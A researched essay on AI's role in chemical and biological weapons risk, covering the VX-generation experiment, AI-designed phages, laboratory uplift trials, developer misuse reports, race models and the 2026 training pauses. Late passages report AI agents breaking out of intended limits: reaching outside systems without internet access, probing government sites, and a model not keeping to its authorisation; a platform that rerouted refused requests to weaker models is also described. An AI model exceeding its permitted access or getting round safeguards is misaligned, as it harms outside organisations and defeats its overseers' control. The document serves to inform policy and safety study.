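A test that only puts questions to a model produces no chemical or biological agent, and its purpose is protective if the testers want to find a danger and block it. The type and quantity of an agent start to matter once testers work in a laboratory. They could easily justify a small sample of a harmless virus that stands in for a dangerous one, but not a large stock of something lethal.

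Outsiders can't see an organisation's purpose, so they usually have to infer it from what the organisation makes, how much it makes, and whom it tells. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking that countries comply, and an attempt to negotiate one failed, according to law professor Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov's introduction to the treaty for the UN's legal library. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, but they visit chemical plants rather than data centres.

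### The molecules that nobody made

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that studies defence against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak at an arms-control conference. The organisers wanted to know how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. In a paper published the following year, the company's staff admitted they had never thought about it. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduces part of that paper.

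The company had a program that generates molecules and scores them. Normally it rewards a molecule that seems likely to act on a disease and penalises one that seems likely to be poisonous. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity as well. In less than six hours on the company's server, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents ever made, and other known chemical weapons. The program also generated new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic, although its training data contained no nerve agents.

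Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of methods for designing cancer drugs, points out that the experiment therefore showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but not how poisonous the molecules are. Their toxicity was only estimated by another piece of software, and many might have been harmless, unstable or impossible to make. The researchers held back the details of their method, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more.

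The experiment frightened a lot of people. Ekins lists invitations from the White House and the Defense Department, and a phone call from the FBI. In a reply, *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". He has a point. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, it used a nerve agent that chemists had known for more than 50 years. The cult had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant, and it killed 13 people. Thousands of new formulas wouldn't have helped it much, because it struggled to make the poison and spread it.

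New molecules could still help a better-equipped attacker, for instance if detectors missed them or they were not on lists of controlled chemicals. A government with a chemical industry would be much more able to exploit such gaps than a cult.

The experiment was lawful under the general purpose criterion because the researchers made no chemical and wanted to warn arms-control officials. Someone working for an army could have run the same program for the same six hours and produced an identical list, so it is hard to judge purpose from computer files alone. The experiment is weak evidence about frontier developers, because the company was tiny and its program could only design molecules.

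### Sixteen viruses that infect bacteria

In September 2025 scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, announced that they had used AI to design complete viruses. The journal *Science* published their paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and can't infect people. Doctors hope to use bacteriophages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

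The team used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers chose as their template a phage called ΦX174, which has only 11 genes and which biologists have studied for decades. They trained the models further on about 15,000 related phages, used them to generate thousands of new genomes, and discarded the least promising with other software. They then made nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

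The sixteen phages differed from any known natural phage, and some multiplied faster than the original. A mixture of them quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, which a similar mixture of natural phages failed to do. Doctors would want phages that can get round bacteria's defences, but people fear the same ability in a virus that infects humans.

As a precaution, the models' makers excluded all viruses that infect people, animals or plants from the training data. King and colleagues say this prevents Evo 2 from designing such viruses. The precaution seems to work for the model as released, and the makers of general chatbots could at least attempt something similar.

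Leaving dangerous data out of training is a less secure safeguard once other people have the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes a later study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 harmful human viruses. The retrained model gained a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that escape immunity. That is far from being able to design a dangerous variant, but the study showed that someone with the right data can restore part of what the developers left out. The nerve-agent experiment also suggests that leaving out data has limits, since its program generated VX even though VX was not in its training data.

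Chan and colleagues add that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. To cause a pandemic, a newly designed virus would have to reproduce well in people, spread between them, make them ill and survive their immune defences, and a change that improves one of these abilities can weaken another. The phage designers also had a safe, fast test of which of their 300 designs worked, but someone designing a human virus would have no comparable test.

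General models are starting to do some of this specialist work. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, working by itself, has designed new proteins that later worked in the laboratory. So far the best-known warnings have come from a small drug company and a group of academics, but the gap between their tools and those of frontier developers is narrowing.

### From the screen to the laboratory bench

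"Uplift" is how much better people do at a harmful task with a tool than without it. Most early studies compared chatbots with an ordinary internet search and found little uplift. In a test of GPT-4 with 100 people, OpenAI measured at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with AI and those written without it. However, both studies were based on written answers and used models that are now very old.

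*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and nobody was allowed to teach them anything except safety.

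The participants tried to learn the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus common in gene therapy and split the work into separate tasks so that nobody practised the whole process. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

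The trial did not show that AI helped novices finish, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Before the trial, the researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from a drop of about a quarter in the success rate to more than a doubling. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, which is a reason to take the positive estimate seriously. But the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less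 weight than the planned comparison.

| What the researchers measured | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who completed the core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Novices who learned to grow human cells (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Novices' accuracy on computer-only biology tasks (Chan and colleagues, citing a 2026 study) | 4.16 times more accurate | The baseline |
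| Correct answers to specialist laboratory questions (Chan and colleagues, citing the Virology Capabilities Test) | 43.8% (the best model alone) | 22.1% (virologists, in their own fields) |

A model can outscore virologists on questions about what went wrong in an experiment and still be of limited use to a student who can't tell whether her cells look healthy. Participants in both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single chatbot, presumably because they could watch someone's hands. The models also made mistakes with DNA sequences that a beginner couldn't spot.

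### Whether hands-on skill can be put into words

The usual explanation for results like these is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working beside someone who has it. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND analysis, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than most safety assessments assume. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemistry to build a bomb. They argue that what makes such a project succeed can be described in words, and that a language model can therefore supply it.

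The researchers tested this by asking three models from 2024 how to recover live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

But nobody followed the instructions. When Hong and colleagues gave novices better models, very few finished even a simplified version of similar work. A bomb-maker also gets clearer feedback than someone growing a virus, who may not know for weeks that a step has failed.

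One of the trial's findings does support Brent and McKelvey. Growing human cells is a classic example of a skill that supposedly requires a mentor, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. Patient students could therefore learn at least some of the tacit knowledge from videos. The participants also had only eight weeks and no particular motivation. A fanatic with two years might do much better, although he would have to find his own laboratory and materials, which the trial provided.

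Experts who have questioned the models directly tend to be more worried than the trial results suggest. In 2023 Anthropic reported that biosecurity specialists had spent more than 150 hours testing Claude and found that it sometimes gave expert-level answers on harmful subjects, though not often in most areas. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, who sees a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer and piecing one together from search results.

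These experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they are better placed to judge what a model knows than what a beginner would get out of it. Their advantage also suggests that trials with novices may be testing the wrong people. Chan and colleagues think someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask precise questions and notice errors. An organised group could gain even more by combining several people's skills.

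The trial's other obvious limitation is the age of its models, most of which dated from the first half of 2025. Current models are far more capable. The results are reasonable evidence against claims made in 2025 that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a virologist, but they can't rule out a much larger effect now. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that terrorism is rare because most people don't want to do it. The few who do seldom have the expertise, and the danger is that AI might give it to them. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety gave a more alarming forecast in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), saying that his organisation anticipated a biological equivalent of the shock over Mythos, and potentially "a real societal-scale bioweapon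 incident in the next year". He offered no probability, and nothing in the uplift studies would justify predicting such an incident with confidence.

The Irish Times reports that Cambridge researchers found members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, using several leading AI models, including for help with explosives. This shows that militants are willing to try using chatbots for weapons and that the companies' safeguards sometimes fail. Such explosives can kill many people, but they aren't a means of mass harm.

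### What the developers have found

When OpenAI and Anthropic warned about biological weapons in 2025, each acted as though its model had reached a risk threshold without having shown that it had. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make known weapons.

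Anthropic's concern has since moved to more skilled users. In a September 2026 report on misuse, it said that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For today's models, it said that the evidence was no longer certain and that it couldn't give the same assurance, according to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*. The statement doesn't establish that current models pose this danger, or say that any model could design a new weapon. Still, it is worrying that the earlier reassurance lasted only about a year.

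The report described five cases in which Anthropic had stopped people from using Claude for worrying biological work. They included the request about chikungunya and work on bird flu, relatives of smallpox, and toxins. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in a 30-day period. The people in the five cases were working scientists, and the company said it couldn't be certain whether users meant harm.

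The bird-flu case shows how hard it is to apply the general purpose criterion from a distance. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals. Scientists study these adaptations to recognise natural strains that might cause a pandemic, but the same findings could help someone make such a strain. Anthropic could read the conversation but couldn't see the laboratory, samples or funders. It estimated that Claude gave only limited help, partly because its filters had blocked the researcher from using its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*.

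In the chikungunya case, Anthropic linked the proposed research to a military institute, although the grant application called the researchers civilians. The user reached Claude through another company's platform, which bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically sent it to models with weaker safeguards. This rerouting is better evidence of a competitive problem than most of what critics cite. One company's caution has limited effect if its refusals send customers to a less careful company, and each company can reason that refusing will make no difference.

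Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and techniques. There are good reasons not to publish the techniques, but naming the institutions would have let other governments check whether a military laboratory was involved.

### Why testers have to bring out the danger

A tester who asks a chatbot for something dangerous and is refused doesn't learn what a determined user could do, because that user might rephrase the request, get past the filters, or obtain a copy of the model without them. To find out, testers have to remove the safeguards, connect the model to scientific software, and have experts draw out its best answers. Hong and colleagues switched the filters off for this reason. As a result, a good safety test can look to outsiders like an attempt to build something harmful.

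A developer's testing differs from a weapons programme in how the results are used. If a weapons laboratory finds that a model can help make a pathogen more lethal, it has made progress and will use the result. If a developer's testers find the same thing, the company has to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release, all of which cost it money, so it would be relieved if the model failed the test. Testing also produces only scores and transcripts, and perhaps a sample of a harmless virus, with no stock of an agent and no means of spreading it.

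Tests can still do harm, because the transcripts might contain correct answers to very dangerous questions and thieves could steal an unfiltered model. Looking back on the nerve-agent experiment, Ekins asks whether it should have happened at all and recommends weighing the risks and benefits before such work begins. Testers can reduce the danger by using harmless stand-ins and keeping the results secret, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that the purpose was protective.

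Governments have long exploited the ambiguity between defensive and offensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention permits research on defences, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it. A developer's claim that its dangerous research is defensive therefore deserves some independent checking.

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will also work with the lab, which is meant to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. One would not expect three rivals to cooperate on safety if they were racing to build such weapons. But if OpenAI and Anthropic pay in full, two-thirds of the money will come from companies whose models the lab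 ought to be judging, which is a poor basis for independence.

### State weapons programmes

The US State Department reports each year on whether countries are complying with arms-control treaties. Its 2024 report concluded that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. It also raised concerns about research in China and Iran that could have military uses, but did not conclude that either country had an active programme. Russia denies the charge and has accused the United States of supporting weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in 2022 that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme there.

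These American findings rest largely on secret intelligence, and the United States is not a neutral judge of Russia or China. Without inspectors, nobody else can confirm or refute them. They should carry more weight than rumour but less than a verified finding.

No public evidence connects any of these programmes to work by a commercial AI developer. The 2024 report accuses governments and doesn't name OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI company as a supplier. The known American military contracts don't mention biological or chemical weapons either. The closest thing to a link is the case Anthropic described involving a military institute, in which the company says it blocked the request and banned the accounts. If that is accurate, someone connected to a state wanted help from a commercial model, and the developer tried to prevent it.

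The absence of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because anyone doing this work would have strong reasons to hide it. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain relatively less from AI than less capable groups would, because states already employ experts. But they point out that even a small improvement could matter more for people with laboratories, private data and a large staff.

A government with a secret programme would still have good reason to avoid OpenAI or Anthropic, which monitor what their customers ask. Developers don't see what users ask a downloaded model, so the government could download an openly available one instead, as researchers linked to China's army did with Llama, and train it further on its own data.

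## What the companies stand to gain or lose

A company that set out to sell a means of mass harm would have few possible buyers. Terrorist groups are poor by a frontier developer's standards, and selling to them is a crime. Most governments have renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty. Biological weapons can also infect the side that uses them, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites this as one proposed reason countries have rarely used them. A private company can, however, legally earn a great deal from nuclear weapons. In 2020 the US Air Force gave the arms maker Northrop Grumman a $13.3 billion contract to develop a new nuclear missile. No public record shows a frontier developer with such a contract.

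A company can profit from carelessness even without such a buyer. Skipping a month of safety tests gives it an extra month of sales, and most of the time nothing goes wrong.

### A small contract and a large threat

The prototype award that Anthropic received in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In May 2026 Anthropic said its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion. The award's yearly maximum is about 0.2% of that, less than one day's revenue, and the actual payments may have been far smaller. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reports that contracts with all government agencies together bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

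Losing the department's goodwill could cost much more. In March, after Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most the award could bring in over a year.

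Much of that loss would have come from ordinary businesses, because Hegseth's order covered military contractors and their partners, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports. For example, an airline that carries troops might have stopped using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

Rao's figure may be too high. He had a reason to aim high because he was asking a judge to act quickly, and his estimate depended on how many customers would read the order in its widest sense. Anthropic still says its exclusion cost it billions in lost business, but *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, notes that no court has set that sum as damages. The company's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the blacklisting, so if it did lose billions, it would otherwise have grown even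 faster.

In June the Commerce Department went further and put worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers to ensure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. According to the full headline of Roytburg's *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026), the problem is that "the government can shut it down".

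So the government has much more leverage through what it can take away than through what it pays. A company could turn down the $100 million a year and hardly notice, but it could not ignore an official who can frighten its other customers or stop it from selling its best models.

Anthropic's stock market listing has given officials another way to apply pressure. On 20 November, the day after the shares began trading, Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares, which had closed at $97.17, were trading at around $87.63 before the market opened that morning. It also describes them as already sliding while he spoke, and newly listed shares often swing that much, so nobody can say how much of the fall he caused.

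Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". He was describing ordinary military work and asked for nothing on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. But this is the clearest case of someone with power over a frontier developer penalising it for refusing to help with weapons.

### Lawsuits, staff and customers

Liability should make a company careful, but only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people could sue over harm its models cause, CBS News reports. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that measure, an accident that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of damage, several times the value of any AI company, and Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover the rest. The law therefore gives a developer a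 strong reason to prevent a $1 billion accident but hardly any extra reason to prevent one a thousand times worse.

Anthropic also warns investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but would bear only part of the damage from its own carelessness.

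Losing staff is expensive. Zvi calculates that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and yearly revenue of $6.6 million per employee. On that average, 15 employees account for as much revenue as the military award could bring in. The average doesn't measure what a company loses when a particular person leaves, but a few dozen researchers resigning over weapons could plausibly do more damage than losing the award.

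Staff have had mixed success using this power. Protests helped push Google out of Maven in 2018, but more than 600 objectors didn't keep it off the classified networks this year. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that several researchers left OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024 because they thought release dates were taking priority over safety precautions. People who resign can warn the public, but they can no longer argue for caution inside the company.

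Anthropic's refusal of the department won it some support from others in the technology industry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. But Nolan quotes the prospectus as warning of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the lawsuits end, and reports that customers might put off buying Claude or demand extra protection in their contracts.

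The quarrel with the government didn't put investors off. The listing raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it. Investors may have liked the company's growth and merely tolerated the quarrel, and they had little say in it anyway. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*, a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the stockholders' vote. Amodei can therefore refuse the government without asking shareholders, and he could also slow down over their objections.

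Many customers want models that refuse less. The department asked OpenAI for one, and security researchers complained until OpenAI supplied another. A customer whom Claude turns away can also switch to an open model, which anybody can download and modify. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites figures from Vercel, a service that passes developers' requests to different AI models. Open models processed 13% of Vercel's text in April and more than half in August. Price probably explains most of that growth, since a leading Chinese open model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of what customers spent through Vercel.

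Most people who want fewer refusals have legitimate work to do. If a virologist's questions about vaccines keep setting off a filter, the developer loses a customer, and it can win her back by loosening the filter. But a looser filter also lets through more of the requests it was meant to stop. In this way the market does reward a company for accepting more risk of mass harm, although neither the company nor the customer wants any harm.

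### Where the money rewards haste

TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. The quarter's revenue was $16.8 billion, so these models brought in at least $13.4 billion. That is more than 500 times the $25 million that the military award could have brought in over the same three months.

The Business Times counts about $900 billion in spending commitments by Anthropic as well, nearly all for computing power, with about $70 billion due within a year. At last quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year. Contracts fix much of this spending, so Anthropic must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell.

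Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors who don't adopt them. A pause of a few weeks would lose it sales and perhaps its lead, but would not threaten its survival. The company had about $132 billion in cash and investments in June, before the listing brought in more.

### Why two teams that fear disaster still cut safety

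*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can make developers careless even if they all dread a disaster. In its model, the team with the highest score for capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if its rival succeeds. At an enmity of 1, the team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster, while at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

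Suppose two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Enmity is 1, meaning a win is worth 1 more to each team than a loss. Both begin at full safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety, and its rival does the same.

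The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. There, a win is worth only 0.5 more than a loss, so the gain from another small cut has fallen to 0.005 and no longer exceeds the cost. The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity had been 0.5, the gain from the first cut would have been only 0.005, and neither team would have had a reason to make it.

The result depends on what information the teams have. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when the two teams' capabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

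| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 65% | 53% |
| Both teams' | 70% | 40% |

In the model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows its rival is close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead. Knowing a rival's capability can still help, depending on the level of enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0.5, the stronger team takes more care when it can see that its lead is comfortable.

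Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. In the model, with five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, every team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The risk falls when capability matters more than cutting corners, because skipping precautions then gives a team less of an advantage.

The model explains why companies might neglect safety, but not why anyone would want a weapon, because a disaster scores 0 for every team, including the one that causes it. The teams would be better off if they could all agree to be careful. Two uninformed teams can each expect a score of 0.25 at an enmity of 1, by the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), compared with 0.5 if both keep to full safety. That paper extends the model with a windfall clause, a promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. The clause makes losing less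 bad, which works much like lowering enmity.

### Whether a bigger danger slows the race

AI companies keep releasing new products, so the race model, with its single finish, doesn't fit them. TechCentral.ie observes that no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. A company that loses this quarter can win the next, so it has less reason to risk everything on one release.

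Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race of this longer kind. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and going faster than safety research allows exposes both to the same disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports their finding that the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold each other to a slower pace.

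This qualifies the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues in two ways. A large enough danger can stop the race, and secrecy does harm, whereas it made the teams in their model safer. The results differ because the firms here can respond to each other. A company might agree to slow down if it could check that its rival had slowed down too, but it can't check a model that the rival is hiding.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the gloomier conclusion that players race however large the catastrophe is. If a disaster would hurt a company equally whoever caused it, and the company expects its rival to go ahead anyway, holding back doesn't spare it the disaster and only gives up the advantage of being first. The argument is valid for a company that is sure its rival won't wait, but much weaker if waiting might persuade the rival to wait too.

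*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates the contest from two other reasons to hurry: impatience for profit and the harm that a disaster does to others. A company with no rivals could still be impatient, so ending the race would not make anyone as careful as the public might want.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk for the player who chose it, and only for that player. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' decisions were influenced by the size of the risk, their own early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear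 of falling behind. Their appetite for risk alone couldn't explain the results.

Players in a laboratory game have little to lose, while a company has a board, lawyers and customers to answer to. The experiment still suggests that a company is more likely to cut corners when it has just lost its lead than when it is comfortably ahead.

### The pauses of 2026

The year began much as the race model would predict. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and reviewers found that other leading companies had weakened theirs too. A promise to stop puts a company at a disadvantage if nobody else stops. Anthropic's remark to investors about safety slowing it down shows that it understood this, but doesn't prove that this was why it dropped the pledge.

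Then the companies began to pause anyway.

| When | Company | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run | Training restarted, the largest run on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and its riskier reinforcement learning | The pause in training lasted several weeks |
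| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Delayed by at least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company was also moving resources towards safety. On 31 August, Anthropic described its own summer pauses, a month after disclosing that its models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests.

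OpenAI's next pause came after an agent in training, which should have had no internet access, reached another company's chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

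Over eleven days, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and decided to train its most capable models without internet access until it has better safeguards. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research later found several more weaknesses.

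The shelved release is a bigger sacrifice because a finished model, unlike a training run, earns money. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. By late October Zvi was looking ahead to version 6.2 instead.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the race model, in which no company can risk stopping first. OpenAI paused training twice without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. The most likely reason is that the danger had begun to affect OpenAI itself. Its agents had broken into another company, and it had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. These consequences fell mainly on OpenAI, like the private risk in the laboratory experiment. A company has less to gain from preventing a catastrophe that would harm everyone,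 so the pauses are weaker evidence of how it would respond to that kind of danger.

The calls to slow down were meant to deal with that problem. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on pace, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Zvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't pace the frontier alone and that the rest of the plan has to apply to the whole industry. A team in the race model would behave the same way if it wanted full safety but expected to lose by choosing it first.

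Six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September. Auditors could check for hidden capabilities, which would make it easier for a company to trust a rival's promise. But they can't enforce a slower pace that nobody has agreed on, and the industry still had no such agreement when Altman and Brockman asked for shared standards on 30 November.

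Anthropic's delay in November therefore went further than investors would have expected from its prospectus. It also came at an easy time for the company, which had just raised a record sum and, in Zvi's opinion in October, clearly had the best model on sale. If the experiment's findings apply here, outsiders would have learned more from a delay in the summer, when Anthropic was losing ground to OpenAI.

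The pauses have held only in part. OpenAI has resumed training under stricter rules, and it announced GPT-6 Cyber within five weeks of doing so. Anthropic's delay has not yet been tested. Anthropic has said only that it will wait at least six weeks from the announcement, which would be until 11 January 2027.

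## What evidence would show a race for weapons

In an arms race, each side arms because the other does. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write the causes of war as equations while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race has two:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The two sides have x and y units of arms, and t is time, so dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those stocks change. k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. a and b measure fatigue, which is how much a side's existing arms hold back its further spending. The grievances, g and h, are what each side would add every year even if neither had any arms. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) quotes Richardson's warning that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

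Suppose that both sides start with no arms and that the fatigue coefficients, a and b, and the grievances, g and h, are all 1. The sides are identical, so their stocks, x and y, are always equal. If k and l, which measure how strongly each side reacts to its rival, are 0.5, each stock grows by 1 − 0.5x a year. Growth stops at 2 units, where fatigue takes away 2 a year while grievance and the reaction to the rival add 1 each. If k and l are 1.2, each stock grows by 1 + 0.2x a year, so both sides build faster as their stocks grow.

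| Years from the start | Arms on each side if k = l = 0.5 | Arms on each side if k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

When both sides have a grievance, the stocks level off if ab is greater than kl and grow without limit if ab is smaller. In both cases here ab is 1, and kl is 0.25 in the case where the stocks level off and 1.44 in the case where they keep growing.

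Even in the calm case, the balance can break down if both sides act on old information. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) gives a formula for the longest delay the balance can survive, which is about 1.05 years with the numbers above. If both sides respond to figures older than that, any small difference between them grows into widening swings, with one side building up while the other cuts back. An observer who looked only for both sides growing together would miss this pattern.

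Adding a third side can also start a race. If k is 0.6 and fatigue is 1, two identical sides settle down. With three, each reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction is 1.2, which is more than fatigue, and all three follow the runaway column. There are more than two frontier developers, so a study of OpenAI and Anthropic alone could find that the two wouldn't race by themselves and miss the effect of the other developers.

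### What x and y would be for AI companies

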